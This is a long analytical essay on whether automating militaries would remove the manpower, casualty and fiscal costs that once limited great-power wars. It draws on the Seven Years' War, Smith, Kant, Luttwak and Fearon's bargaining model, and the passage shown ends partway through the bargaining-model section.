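# Whether automated militaries would remove the costs that once kept great-power wars limited

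## The argument, and the three costs it concerns

A limited war is one that stays within bounds in its aims, intensity or length. Many wars among the great powers of eighteenth-century Europe were limited in at least one of these ways. (A great power is a state strong enough that the others must take it into account in any major war.) Rulers fought often, but trained soldiers were scarce and slow to replace, and money tended to run out before either side could defeat the other completely.

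Armed forces are now automating some of the work soldiers do. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) reports that China and Russia have set 2028 to 2030 as the target for beginning major automation of their militaries, and that the United States planned to start sooner. It is an open question whether the old limits on great-power war would survive between automated armies.

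One answer is that machines lower the costs of war, making it more common or less limited. Another is that they shift those costs elsewhere and add new ones. The two answers can overlap, because shifting a cost from soldiers' families to taxpayers can make war easier to start. Much depends on which cost is meant and who bears it.

### Manpower, casualties and money

The manpower restraint is the limit set by how many people a state can recruit, train, keep and replace. Prussia reached this limit late in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when it could no longer replace the trained infantry it had lost. The casualty restraint is the limit set by a ruler's or a public's unwillingness to lose its own people. American deaths in Vietnam, for example, added to protest at home. The fiscal restraint is the limit set by what a state can tax, borrow and spend. Britain borrowed to fight the Seven Years'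 War, and by the end its ministers wanted peace partly because of the debt.

A soldier's death imposes all three costs, because the army loses a trained person, a family grieves and the treasury must pay for a replacement. The loss of a machine is mainly financial. The three costs therefore need separate treatment, even though they usually rose and fell together when armies consisted of people.

These costs also reinforce one another. The magazine Responsible Statecraft has suggested that a government with less need to recruit soldiers also has less need to persuade the public to support a war. On this view, recruitment forces a government to justify the war to the people it wants to send.

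The fiscal restraint involves more than one cost. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at the RAND School of Public Policy, separates the cost of mobilizing forces from the economic cost of fighting. It advises the United States to use technology to lower the first rather than the second, because a country that can mobilize cheaply makes a more believable promise to defend others and so may deter an attack. If that is right, lowering the cost of mobilization would make war less likely.

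### Remote control and autonomy

An automated military is a force in which machines do most of the fighting and supply work, whether people control those machines remotely or the machines choose their own actions. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and covers only weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

The remotely piloted aircraft that the United States has flown over Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen belong to the first kind. A pilot far from the war watches a screen and decides whether to fire. The Patriot air-defense missile has a fully autonomous mode in which the battery classifies an incoming object as hostile, tracks it and attacks it, because human reflexes are too slow. Some offensive weapons also operate autonomously. The Israeli Harpy, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, is a loitering munition, a single-use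 aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. It searches for radars whose exact positions were unknown at launch.

In practice the boundary is blurry. Militaries and manufacturers like to say that a human remains "in the loop", but Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the phrase is losing its meaning. It used to imply hands-on control but now often covers a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

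None of this matters very much for the casualty restraint. A pilot at a distant base is as safe as a programmer, so a remotely steered force already spares its owner's soldiers. Kyle Bogosian, who has served in a field artillery unit, made this point against proposals to ban autonomous weapons. He argued that if governments wanted to protect their soldiers and robots were effective, remote control would have the same effect on the willingness to fight as autonomy (Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post on a forum for effective altruists).

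Remotely piloted aircraft do not remove the manpower restraint, because people still have to fly, launch, land and maintain them. *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs*, a 2019 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay on American war-making, points out that these aircraft still need a substantial ground staff, usually based fairly near the area of operations. It adds that their operators suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as troops in combat in the same theaters, so some of the human toll remains. Autonomy could shrink the crews. It also lets a machine keep working where jamming cuts the radio link, or under water, where radio signals barely travel.

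Militaries do not seem to have automated very far by late 2026, though the extent is uncertain. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at United Nations talks in Geneva that November said armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. The talks produced no binding rules, and the participants gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord. Because automation still appears limited, most of the evidence available today concerns remote control, and it bears more directly on casualties than on manpower.

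### What a cost can limit, and who has to pay it

The claim that machines make war cheap is vague about what would change. A cost can affect whether a war starts, a government's aims (such as taking a province or overthrowing its enemy), the intensity of the fighting (how much force a side uses and against what), and the war's length.

A cost that holds down one of these can push up another. The Second World War is the clearest example. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay puts American deaths at 418,500 and Soviet deaths at 24 million, and links part of the gap to the American and British choice to spend much of the war bombing Germany. Against Japan, the United States firebombed cities and dropped two atomic bombs, in large part to avoid the losses it expected from an invasion. American reluctance to lose soldiers restrained one kind of fighting but made the war more intense for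 the people living in those cities.

More recent American wars suggest that casualties may affect how long a war lasts more than whether it starts. The prospect of losses did not stop the invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 or Iraq in 2003, though losses did make it harder to stay. If that pattern is general, replacing soldiers with machines would lengthen wars more than it would increase their number. The pattern comes from one country fighting much weaker opponents, so it deserves only modest confidence.

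A cost restrains a decision only to the extent that it reaches the people who decide. For an eighteenth-century king, losing a battalion largely meant paying to replace it, and the dead men's families had no vote. In a democracy the families can protest, and politicians have reason to listen. Taxpayers can vote too, but a destroyed machine costs each of them very little, and if the government borrows the money they may not notice until years later.

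Some people even gain from the expense, because what the treasury spends on replacement machines is income for the companies that sell them. So when the casualty cost of a war becomes a fiscal cost, political resistance might drop even if the total cost stays the same on paper.

Costs can also fall on people who never agreed to bear them. An enemy with no soldiers to kill may target other people instead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay predicts that terrorist groups will turn to tourists, embassy staff, exchange students and journalists. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that weaker states, no longer able to deter an invader by inflicting losses on the battlefield, might resort to assassination and attacks on civilians.

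The author predicts that such attacks would prolong the war rather than restrain it, even though a government presumably cares about its civilians. Each attack would give the president a fresh reason to continue, and the conflict could go on indefinitely. This is conjecture, but it shows why we can learn little from the size of a cost alone. Civilian deaths may lengthen a war that the same number of dead soldiers might have ended.

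### Who makes each claim

The best-known person to make the first claim is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of present-day AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In a June 2025 podcast interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he said that powerful countries have always been able to invade smaller ones, but that doing so with soldiers means "bodies coming back in bags" and relatives who object. He gave Vietnam as his example. He expected much less protest if the dead were robots, and added that arms makers would be pleased because robots are expensive to replace.

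When the interviewer suggested that the danger was robots malfunctioning, Hinton disagreed, saying the risk remains even if they do exactly what their builders want. He had made a shorter version of the argument in April 2024, in RTÉ's *Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*, where he said such machines would make it much easier for rich countries to wage war on smaller, poorer ones. In June 2026 he said that the war in Ukraine had changed his mind about military applications of AI (Jucan, 2026, *Unul din „nașii AI” afirmă că războiul din Ucraina l-a făcut să*), so the remark about dead robots is best read as his position in 2025.

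Hinton described a strong country invading a weak one. It does not follow that two great powers would fight each other more readily, because each would still face an opponent able to do it enormous damage.

In a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that machines reduce the domestic backlash to a war of aggression against a weaker opponent. Between equals, as in the great-power case, they expect more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which might escalate into something larger. The paper does not test these claims.

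They also assume, optimistically by their own account, that autonomous weapons will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Their argument is meant to hold even then, and to get stronger as the machines improve, because better machines replace more soldiers. Their main recommendation is therefore that countries should not send such weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield.

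Some years earlier, in answer to a 2017 call for a ban, Bogosian called this kind of reasoning "a little bit gross". It would keep soldiers in danger so that politicians will behave, and by the same logic armies should give up body armor and medics. The comparison has some force, but it is consistent to accept body armor and still worry about full automation, because body armor leaves most of the risk to soldiers in place and a fully automated force would remove most of it.

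Bogosian's more important objection is that lost machines are also a cost to governments. If a state values a machine as highly as the soldier it replaces, war is no more attractive than before. If the machines fight better but are more expensive, a government might go to war less often to preserve them. Bogosian concedes, however, that governments may well react to deaths out of proportion to any military loss.

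Bogosian assumes that civilians make up half of all war casualties. On that assumption, robots would raise total casualties only if governments counted the difference between losing a human army and losing a comparable machine army as more than a third of the entire cost of war. Bogosian thought the overall effect could be good or bad, with robots doing more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions.

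Suppose civilians make up a share *c* of the deaths in a typical war, and machines replace every soldier on both sides. Each war then causes *c* times as many deaths as before, so total deaths rise only if the number of wars grows by a factor of more than 1/*c*. The number of wars would have to more than double if *c* is one half, or increase by more than a third if *c* is three quarters.

This assumes that each war kills as many civilians as before, which is doubtful if machines also make wars longer or more intense. It also assumes that both sides automate, but in the invasion Hinton has in mind, the weaker side's soldiers would still die. Because the calculation concerns total deaths, Hinton could be right that wars would be more frequent while Bogosian is right that fewer people would die in them.

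The two sides also disagree about escalation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that small clashes between equals will spread, while Bogosian thinks that a clash which destroys only machines is less politically painful. One government can compensate another for lost equipment but not for lost soldiers. Both effects seem plausible. A government that can easily accept the loss of a drone is easier to placate, but it is also more tempted to send the drone somewhere dangerous.

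### What evidence there is

No two great powers have yet fought a war mainly with machines, so every case is partial. The Seven Years' War shows the three restraints acting on great powers, but without the machines. Ukraine and Russia use huge numbers of machines, but also very large numbers of soldiers. The United States can strike from a distance with almost no danger to its own people, but its targets have been states and groups that could do little in return. Formal models can predict what should happen when the costs of fighting fall, provided that their assumptions hold.

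Survey experiments can isolate the effect of robots on public opinion, but they ask about hypothetical wars. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed intervention, and that moral arguments affected that support the most. This result fits poorly with Hinton's argument. However, a study of one public and one scenario cannot settle the question, particularly for governments that pay limited attention to public opinion.

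*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that most of the emerging writing on AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics, with less about how AI might improve bargaining between states. The claim that machines would loosen the limits on war has therefore had more advocates than the claim that AI might supply limits of its own, but the number of advocates is a poor guide to which claim is correct.

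## Prussia and Britain in the Seven Years' War: what scarce soldiers and borrowed money limited

The Seven Years' War began in Europe in August 1756, when Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Saxony. By the next summer he was fighting Austria, France, Russia, Sweden and many of the smaller German states. Britain, his one powerful ally, mainly wanted to beat France at sea and in the colonies. Prussia's worst shortage was of trained soldiers. Britain could find soldiers abroad but had to borrow heavily to pay for them. Comparing the two allies partly separates the limits set by manpower from those set by money.

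### How Prussia ran out of trained men

Prussia kept a much larger army than a state of its size normally could. In 1740, according to Macmillan's *War and Diplomacy*, a history textbook, it had the third or fourth largest army in Europe but ranked only tenth in population and thirteenth in land area. Under Frederick, military spending rose to two-thirds of the state's revenue. The army grew from about 150,000 men when the war began to 260,000 by 1762, which Weapons and Warfare's *The Strategic Level* puts at seven percent of the population. In 1740 the share had been 3.6 percent, already the highest in Europe.

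Many of these men came through the canton system, under which each regiment recruited from its own district. In peacetime the army took only men at least 1.72 meters tall, because shorter men could not load a long-barreled musket quickly, and it sent its recruits home to their farms or trades for most of the year. It usually exempted economically valuable groups altogether. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *The military in the Seven Years' War*, a lecture on the Prussian army, explains that kings preferred to fill the remaining places with "foreigners" who enlisted for pay, so that their own subjects could keep working.

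In *General Principles of War*, confidential instructions he wrote in 1748 and issued to his generals in 1753, Frederick II complained that some of them thought one man as good as another. He wrote that this might be true in other armies, but that a Prussian soldier had two years of drill behind him, and a regiment that lost him and replaced him badly would suffer in the long run. Soldiers needed the drill because loading a musket took a complicated sequence of movements, which the infantry had to perform more than three times a minute, in lines three men deep, under enemy fire.

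Frederick believed that half the men in his regiments were mercenaries and would run away whenever they could. According to the lecture, "foreigner" is a misleading word for these mercenaries, because many came from a neighboring village that belonged to another lord, and others were Prussian subjects who were exempt from canton service and had signed a contract. Even so, fear of desertion governed much of the army's routine. Frederick told his generals not to camp near large forests, to avoid night marches, to have cavalry patrols ride beside the infantry through woods, and to invent a pleasant reason for any retreat. The official punishments for desertion were savage, but only an unlucky few suffered them. When too many men had run away, the army issued a general pardon because it needed them back.

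Prussia then lost these men in the war much faster than it could train replacements. The table gives rounded figures for six of Frederick's largest battles. Historians' counts differ somewhat, and casualties here include the wounded, captured and missing as well as the dead.

| Battle | Prussian army | Prussian casualties | Share lost | Result for Prussia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, May 1757 | 64,000 | 14,000 | 22% | Victory |
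| Kolin, June 1757 | 34,000 | 14,000 | 41% | Defeat |
| Leuthen, December 1757 | 34,000 | 6,000 | 18% | Victory |
| Zorndorf, August 1758 | 36,000 | 13,000 | 36% | Indecisive |
| Kunersdorf, August 1759 | 50,000 | 19,000 | 38% | Defeat |
| Torgau, November 1760 | 49,000 | 17,000 | 35% | Victory |

Prussia suffered about 83,000 casualties on these six days, more than half the number of soldiers it had at the outset. It lost heavily even when it won, as at Torgau, where a third of the army fell. According to the lecture, infections, poor medical care and bad food killed far more Prussian soldiers than the fighting did. Macmillan puts deaths from battle and disease together at some 160,000, more than the entire army of 1756.

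That is about 23,000 deaths a year over seven years. If each replacement needed two years of drill, Prussia would have had to keep some 46,000 recruits in training at any time to replace the dead, and more to replace prisoners, deserters and men too badly wounded to return. It could not train nearly that many. *Frederick the Great's Military Instruction to Generals*, an older and fuller translation of the same instructions, requires only that recruits reach winter quarters early enough for officers to make them fit for duty by spring. A wartime replacement therefore got a few months of training.

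According to the same passage, generals wintering in enemy country should take recruits from it, by force if the local authorities would not supply them. Frederick did this on a large scale in October 1756, when the Saxon army of about 18,000 surrendered and he put most of it into Prussian uniform. A large share of these men deserted within a year. Austria eventually stopped exchanging prisoners because it knew Prussia needed its captured men back more than Austria needed its own.

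As the tall men ran out, the cantons sent shorter ones. Enemy troops cut off recruits from East Prussia and some of the western provinces by occupying them. Regiments lost the local ties that had helped hold them together. According to the lecture, by 1759 at the latest all sides' armies were a mixture of conscripts, men taken from occupied territory, enlisted prisoners and more or less willing mercenaries.

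Historians disagree about how much worse these soldiers were. Christopher Duffy, quoted by Kurtz (2014) on a history blog, wrote that the war destroyed the army Frederick had inherited from his father, and that the one he built after 1763 was inferior in almost every respect. According to the lecture, the wartime armies were as effective and flexible at the end of the war as at the start. The two judgments concern different years, and Duffy also blames the later army's decline on Frederick's growing contempt for his own officers and men. It seems safest to conclude that a hastily trained army could still fight, but Prussia could no longer replace the army it had started with.

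### What scarcity did to Frederick's choices in the field

Frederick at first saw his shortage of soldiers as a reason to seek battle. He wrote in *General Principles* that a purely defensive campaign was useless, partly because an army that keeps withdrawing loses more men to desertion than it would in the bloodiest battle. Since he would lose soldiers either way, he preferred to risk them in decisive action.

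Frederick also wanted his wars short. He wrote in the *Military Instruction* that a long war would slowly relax the army's discipline, depopulate the country and exhaust its resources, so generals should finish every undertaking quickly. He advised against distant campaigns, citing Charles XII of Sweden, whose army was ruined deep in Ukraine. He was more sparing in his tactics, though, and had vowed never to attack a village unless he absolutely had to, because such attacks could lose him the best of his infantry. So at least in Frederick's mind before 1756, the shortage of soldiers limited how long and how far from home he should fight, but made the fighting more intense.

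The supply system also discouraged long marches. Armies depended on magazines, stores of flour and fodder that officials filled in advance, if possible beside a navigable river. A Prussian soldier on campaign received two pounds of bread a day, so an army of 50,000 needed about 45 metric tons a day. Regimental wagons carried bread for eight days, and the supply service could transport another month's provisions. Feeding the horses was harder. Frederick noted that an army living on stored fodder could seldom go far from its magazines, because a whole province sometimes could not provide enough carts to move the fodder.

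These limits also applied to Frederick's enemies, and they may have saved him at least once. After Kunersdorf, he thought his state was finished. But the Russian commander, Pyotr Saltykov, whose side had lost about 16,000 men, did not march on Berlin. Quarrels between the Russians and Austrians also contributed to the delay.

In 1759 Frederick still wrote, "I have so many enemies that I have no choice but to attack," in a letter quoted in EBSCO's *Era of Frederick the Great*. He added that he kept going by accumulating small advantages. After Torgau he largely gave up seeking great battles. In 1761 he dug in at Bunzelwitz in Silesia with about 50,000 men and waited for several weeks facing a combined Austrian and Russian army more than twice as large. The allies did not attack, and the Russians left when food ran short. This was close to the defensive warfare he had told his generals was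 useless, and he adopted it because he could not have replaced another lost army.

Frederick also bought more guns. By the last year of the war he had 662 pieces of artillery, not counting heavy siege guns, according to Weapons and Warfare. The site explains that he had learned from battle after battle in which cannon inflicted the heaviest casualties. The increase was probably also partly an early replacement of soldiers by equipment.

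The shortage of men therefore led Frederick to seek battle while he had good infantry and to avoid it once he had lost them. It did not produce the short war he wanted.

### How Prussia and Britain paid

Frederick had three main sources of money besides ordinary taxes. He occupied Saxony and extracted large payments from it throughout the war. He also took a British subsidy of £670,000 a year from 1758 to 1761, which covered about one-fifth of Prussian war spending according to Weapons and Warfare. That implies the war cost Prussia about £3.35 million a year. Finally, he debased the coinage. His mints put less silver into each coin, and he paid his bills in the new coins at their old face value.

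Before the war, Prussian mints made 14 thalers from a mark, a fixed weight of silver. By the later years of the war, they made 30 or more in some issues. Frederick also used captured Saxon dies to strike debased coins and let them circulate in Saxony and Poland, so that foreigners bore part of the loss. The profits roughly equaled the British subsidy. Debasement works like a tax that needs no vote, and it falls hardest on people with fixed incomes, such as officials. When Frederick restored the coinage after the war, people who still held the debased coins lost again.

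Prussia thus finished the war with very little public debt. Frederick could keep fighting despite limited money because he passed much of the cost to Saxons, British taxpayers and anyone who accepted his coins. He found it harder to make others supply his soldiers, as the Saxon regiments showed.

Britain's government could not debase its coinage in this way, but it could borrow more cheaply than any rival. Investors trusted it because, by the 1750s, Parliament backed the state's debts and voted particular taxes to pay the interest. By contrast, Martin van Creveld recalls in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Emperor Maximilian I was so short of money when he died in 1519 that no inn would take in him and his followers. Britain borrowed about 37 percent of what it spent during the Seven Years' War. Its public debt rose from about £74 million to about £133 million, and afterwards interest took roughly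 half of the government's annual revenue.

Debt did restrain Britain in the end. George III's new ministers wanted peace and stopped paying Frederick in 1762. In the Treaty of Paris of 1763, Britain kept Canada but gave France back its rich sugar islands in the West Indies, which angered those who wanted to fight on for more. Debt was only one reason for making peace, since Britain had by then won most of what it had gone to war for. But it seems to have shortened the war and limited Britain's demands, though it took seven years to do so and had done little to prevent the war.

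Britain's debt helped to end the war, but it also contributed to a new one in America. Parliament tried to tax the colonists to pay for troops there, and their resistance led to a war in 1775 that added still more debt.

### Soldiers for hire

Britain made up for its shortage of soldiers largely by hiring foreign troops. It kept a small army in peacetime, mainly because Parliament feared what a king might do with a large one, and it relied on volunteers. During the Seven Years' War it paid for an army in western Germany that kept the French away from Frederick's flank. Most of the men in that army came from Hanover, which George II also ruled, and from small German states such as Hesse-Kassel and Brunswick, whose princes supplied regiments for a fee.

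Britain did the same in the American war, hiring around 30,000 German soldiers. Brunswick sent 5,723 men, of whom 2,708 came home. Some of the rest had died and others had chosen to stay in North America. Brunswick's prince received £750,000 during the war, or about £131 for each man sent. Under his treaty, Britain would pay a fixed sum for every soldier killed, with three wounded men counted as one dead man.

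This arrangement let Britain spend money instead of recruiting and losing more of its own men. The bereaved families were in Brunswick and had no say in British politics, and British ministers could pay for the troops with borrowed money. Britain had loosened the limits that both manpower and money placed on war, without any new kind of weapon. But hired troops were expensive and slow to arrive, and news of their hiring helped persuade many Americans to support independence.

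Prussia had similar reasons for using foreign soldiers. In 1786, the year Frederick died, they made up 110,000 of the 195,000 men in Prussian service. Weapons and Warfare's *Frederick II (1712-1786)* says Prussia kept them because their deaths were easier to bear and because they left more subjects free to work, though they were less disciplined and deserted more readily.

### Smith and Kant on who feels the cost

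In *The Wealth of Nations*, published in 1776 as Britain was beginning to borrow for the American war, Adam Smith argued that public borrowing hides the cost of a war from the people who would otherwise object to it. A government that used taxes to raise all the money it suddenly needed would offend the public and soon turn it against the war. Borrowing lets the government raise taxes only enough to cover the interest, an increase small enough for people to tolerate.

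People who live far from the fighting, Smith continued, then feel hardly any inconvenience. The pleasure of reading about their fleets and armies in the newspaper makes up for the slightly higher taxes. Many are disappointed by peace because it ends this entertainment and their hopes of conquest. Most of the new taxes remain even after peace, because the government has committed them to paying interest on the debt.

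Smith's remedy was to pay for each war from taxes raised in the same year. Wars would then be "more speedily concluded, and less wantonly undertaken", because people who felt the full burden during a war would tire of it sooner, and people who expected that burden would be slower to call for one. Smith thought the public enjoyed following a war when it cost them little, and he did not assume that people were peaceful by nature. Geoffrey Hinton's fear about robots is similar, although Smith was writing about money.

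Immanuel Kant lived in Königsberg, in East Prussia, while Russian troops occupied it during the Seven Years' War. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that citizens whose consent was required for a war would hesitate to give it. They would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own property, repair the damage and then carry a debt that further wars would keep them from paying off. A ruler who treats the state as his property has no such reason to hesitate. He keeps his banquets, hunts and country palaces during a war, so he may start one for a trivial reason, almost as an amusement.

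Kant wanted to forbid several of the practices that had kept the wars of his century going. He argued that states should not borrow for foreign quarrels, because easy credit gave them a war chest that could exceed everyone else's. They should not hire out troops to another state against an enemy the two did not share, because this treated subjects as objects. They should also gradually abolish standing armies, because paying men to kill or be killed, he wrote, seemed to use them as machines and tools in someone else's hands.

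Smith's and Kant's arguments are compatible but point to different weaknesses. Citizens with a vote may still support a war because the bill comes later, as Smith argued, while Kant's subjects may feel every cost and have no vote. If machines did the fighting, Kant's first reason for hesitation, having to fight in person, would largely disappear for the side that owned them. His other reasons would remain if citizens were actually paying and could refuse, though Smith gives grounds for doubting that they would notice the payment in time.

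Neither writer tested his claim against a list of wars, and Britain fits Kant's claim poorly. Parliament had to approve the money for Britain's wars, and it funded one after another. Kant could answer that only a small share of British men could vote, and that those who could seldom fought.

### Whether the costs really kept the war limited

Scarce soldiers and money did not stop Frederick from starting two large wars, in 1740 and 1756. His reasons in 1740 were partly personal. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *The European dimension of the war* traces his seizure of Silesia from Austria to his need to prove himself after years of reproaches from his father, who had thought him unfit to rule.

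But Frederick also attacked when he expected little resistance. He explained in the *Military Instruction* that Austria had only two regiments in Silesia when Emperor Charles VI died in 1740, and that by marching in winter he took in one move what would have needed three or four hard campaigns if he had waited until spring. He was justifying himself to his generals, but his account suggests that the amount of fighting he expected mattered to him and that he badly underestimated it. Keeping Silesia took more than twenty years and two further wars.

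It is also doubtful how limited the Seven Years' War was. Austria and its allies wanted to take back Silesia, share out several of Prussia's provinces and reduce it to a minor state. Their aims were not limited, although the outcome was, because the peace of 1763 restored the old borders in Germany.

Money helps explain why Prussia survived. In the winter of 1761–62 Austria reduced its army because it could no longer pay for it, even though Prussia was close to collapse. Luck mattered at least as much, because the Russian empress Elizabeth died in January 1762 and her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace with him. If she had lived another year or two, her allies might have broken up Prussia, and few people would now cite the war as an example of restraint.

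Some historians think that costs were never the main limit on war. In *The Verdict of Battle*, the legal scholar James Whitman argues that a "law of victory" kept wars limited. Rulers of the time, he says, regarded a pitched battle as a legal procedure for settling a dispute. The side that held the field when the fighting ended had won, and diplomats gave it better peace terms. A ruler who could win a province this way had no need to destroy the enemy's army or ravage its towns. Whitman's main example is Silesia, which he says even Maria Theresa of Austria accepted as lawfully lost after Frederick's victories in the early 1740s.

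The historian David Bell, who reviewed the book for The New Republic in *Is War Civilized?*, was only partly convinced. He thinks aristocratic values mattered more. Most officers were noblemen who prized self-control and honorable display, and they brought the manners of the court and the duel to the battlefield. Bell also says the law of victory describes a minority of the period's battles. Combatants in colonial and civil wars mostly ignored it, and France refused for decades to accept James II's loss of the English throne in 1688. The German states were a special case because they belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union that encouraged them to treat their quarrels as legal disputes.

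The Seven Years' War is another problem for Whitman's argument. If Maria Theresa accepted the verdict on Silesia, it is hard to see why she then built an alliance to reverse it. Frederick won at Prague, Leuthen and Torgau, but none of these victories settled the war.

Bell also points out that war ruined nearly every eighteenth-century state that engaged in it. Rulers fought anyway because they valued glory more than solvency, which counts against the cost explanation. In France, the expense of war eventually helped bring on the Revolution of 1789.

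The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) suggests that shortage alone does not limit war. Rulers then were shorter of money than Frederick was, and good soldiers were also hard to keep. Yet the war devastated large parts of Germany, partly because armies without regular pay lived by plundering. The New York Sun's *The All Against All*, a review of Bell's book *The First Total War*, notes that Bell regards the eighteenth century as unusually restrained. Scarcity seems to have limited wars only when states were rich enough to feed and discipline their troops but too poor to replace them quickly.

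The obvious comparison is the French levy, which made soldiers plentiful. In August 1793 the revolutionary government declared every French person liable to serve the war effort and called up unmarried men between 18 and 25. Within about a year it had some 750,000 men under arms, several times the old royal army. French generals could now accept losses that would have crippled Frederick, and the wars became much larger and lasted, with short breaks, until 1815. But much else had changed too. The government had executed its king and its enemies questioned its right to exist, so ordinary compromise was difficult. It printed paper money and seized supplies, while its armies lived off the land they occupied instead of waiting for supply depots. Men without noble birth could now be promoted. According to the review in History News Network's *David A. Bell*, Bell places much of the blame on ideas,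 since Enlightenment thinkers had come to see war as an evil to be abolished rather than an ordinary part of life, which made it easier to believe in one final war without limits. So although the levy shows what plentiful soldiers made possible, we can't tell from it how much they would have changed under a government with Frederick's aims.

### Luttwak and the return of caution

In his 1995 *Foreign Affairs* article "Toward Post-Heroic Warfare," the American strategist Edward Luttwak proposed that modern states should learn from the eighteenth century. He argued that American officers had inherited their idea of war from Napoleon and the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who had both scorned the careful campaigns of the age before them. In this view, a nation fights for great purposes, uses large forces, seeks a decisive result, and does not treat casualties within reasonable limits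 as a decisive consideration.

Luttwak thought this no longer suited countries whose people would not accept casualties except for the gravest reasons. It left them to choose between a major war and doing nothing. He recommended the older methods of siege, blockade and slow pressure, along with precise bombing that might take months to have an effect. Governments would have to be patient and accept partial results.

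In *Post-Heroic Warfare（犠牲者なき戦争）とその意味*, a paper he gave in Japan in 1999, Luttwak attributed the new caution about casualties to smaller families. Families in the former great powers often had four to six children and expected to lose one or two to disease, while a modern family has about two and expects both to survive. He rejected the common view that television was responsible, because Soviet censors kept the fighting in Afghanistan off the screen and Soviet families still turned against the war. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but never used them in combat, because it judged the risk to their crews too high.

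This makes the eighteenth century an inexact model for modern wars. Frederick was cautious after Torgau because he was short of trained men and could not buy more in time. Prussian families were large, and their grief had little to do with his caution. The modern governments Luttwak describes mostly have enough soldiers but fear the public reaction to losing them. Frederick's manpower restraint and this casualty restraint can look similar on the battlefield, despite their different causes.

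Luttwak did not regard the second as simply good either. He thought that a great power has to be willing to fight for less than vital interests, and that one that cannot tolerate casualties is no longer really a great power. He noted that Western governments let atrocities in Bosnia continue for almost two years before they reluctantly agreed to limited air strikes.

The theory has also had mixed success as a prediction. In an essay for UnHerd about thirty years after coining the phrase, Luttwak wrote that Vladimir Putin had held back Russia's conscripts and two million reservists in 2022 because he feared their mothers' anger. But Russia did call up about 300,000 reservists that September, and it kept fighting through losses many times the 14,453 deaths that Luttwak gives for the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Low birth rates evidently do not stop every government from accepting heavy casualties,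 particularly one that can pay volunteers and silence critics.

In the 1999 paper, Luttwak first suggested two old ways a state might escape the casualty restraint. It could recruit infantry in poorer countries, as Britain recruits Gurkhas from Nepal, or offer foreigners citizenship in return for service. He thought either would make deaths less politically damaging, but he expected armies to resist and doubted that any government would try. He also mentioned that robot weapons were close to being developed. He did not expect them or air power to be enough, because a great power's usual work was restoring order in places like Bosnia and Somalia, which still required soldiers on the ground.

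## What models of war predict when fighting becomes cheap

Smith and Kant assumed that people who feel the cost of a war will be slower to start one. Political scientists who model war mathematically have found another way cost helps keep the peace. Both sides can avoid the cost of a war by making a deal, and the more the war would cost, the more deals both would accept. If machines made war cheaper, both sides would accept fewer deals, and a small misjudgment or shift in power might then rule out all of them.

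### How costs leave room for a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when both sides would have done better to agree on the war's result beforehand, whatever that result was. A government's expectation of gain does little to explain why it went to war, because it could have had the same gain with fewer losses by negotiating.

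His model has two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B takes it. War costs A *cA* and B *cB*, measured on the same scale as the prize. On average, war is worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B. A therefore prefers any share larger than *p* − *cA* to fighting, and B would rather concede any share smaller than *p* + *cB* than fight. Both sides do better than war under any split that gives A a share between those two figures. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width is *cA* + *cB*, the two sides' combined costs of war.

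Suppose the sides are evenly matched, so *p* is 0.5, and war would cost each of them 0.2. Both would then rather accept any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 than fight. If machines cut each side's cost to 0.02, the range shrinks to a tenth of its width, between 0.48 and 0.52. Low costs alone do not cause war in this model, because two governments that agreed about *p* and trusted each other would still settle within that range, however low the costs were.

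The model measures each state's costs as a fraction of what winning is worth to that state. A cost of 0.2 means a fifth of that value, so the same number of dead soldiers is a much larger cost in a dispute over an islet than in a fight for survival.

Fearon's argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely, that neither enjoys gambling for all or nothing, and that both recognize that *p* has some true value. He thinks these assumptions are mild. Governments can usually split even a prize that is hard to divide by adding money or a concession on another issue, and he mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars with each other by holding lotteries for construction contracts.

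A more serious limitation is that the model treats each state as a single decision-maker with a single cost. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he considers them very important in practice. A king like the one Kant described would have a low *cA* even in a war that ruined his subjects. Replacing soldiers with machines might therefore lower *cA* a lot for an elected government but hardly at all for a ruler who never minded the deaths.

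### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B still puts A's chance at 0.5. With costs of 0.2 each, A insists on at least 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.7, so any split in that range satisfies both. With costs of 0.02 each, A insists on at least 0.58 and B will concede no more than 0.52. No split satisfies both, so the same disagreement now leads to war. In general, no deal is possible when A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than their combined costs.

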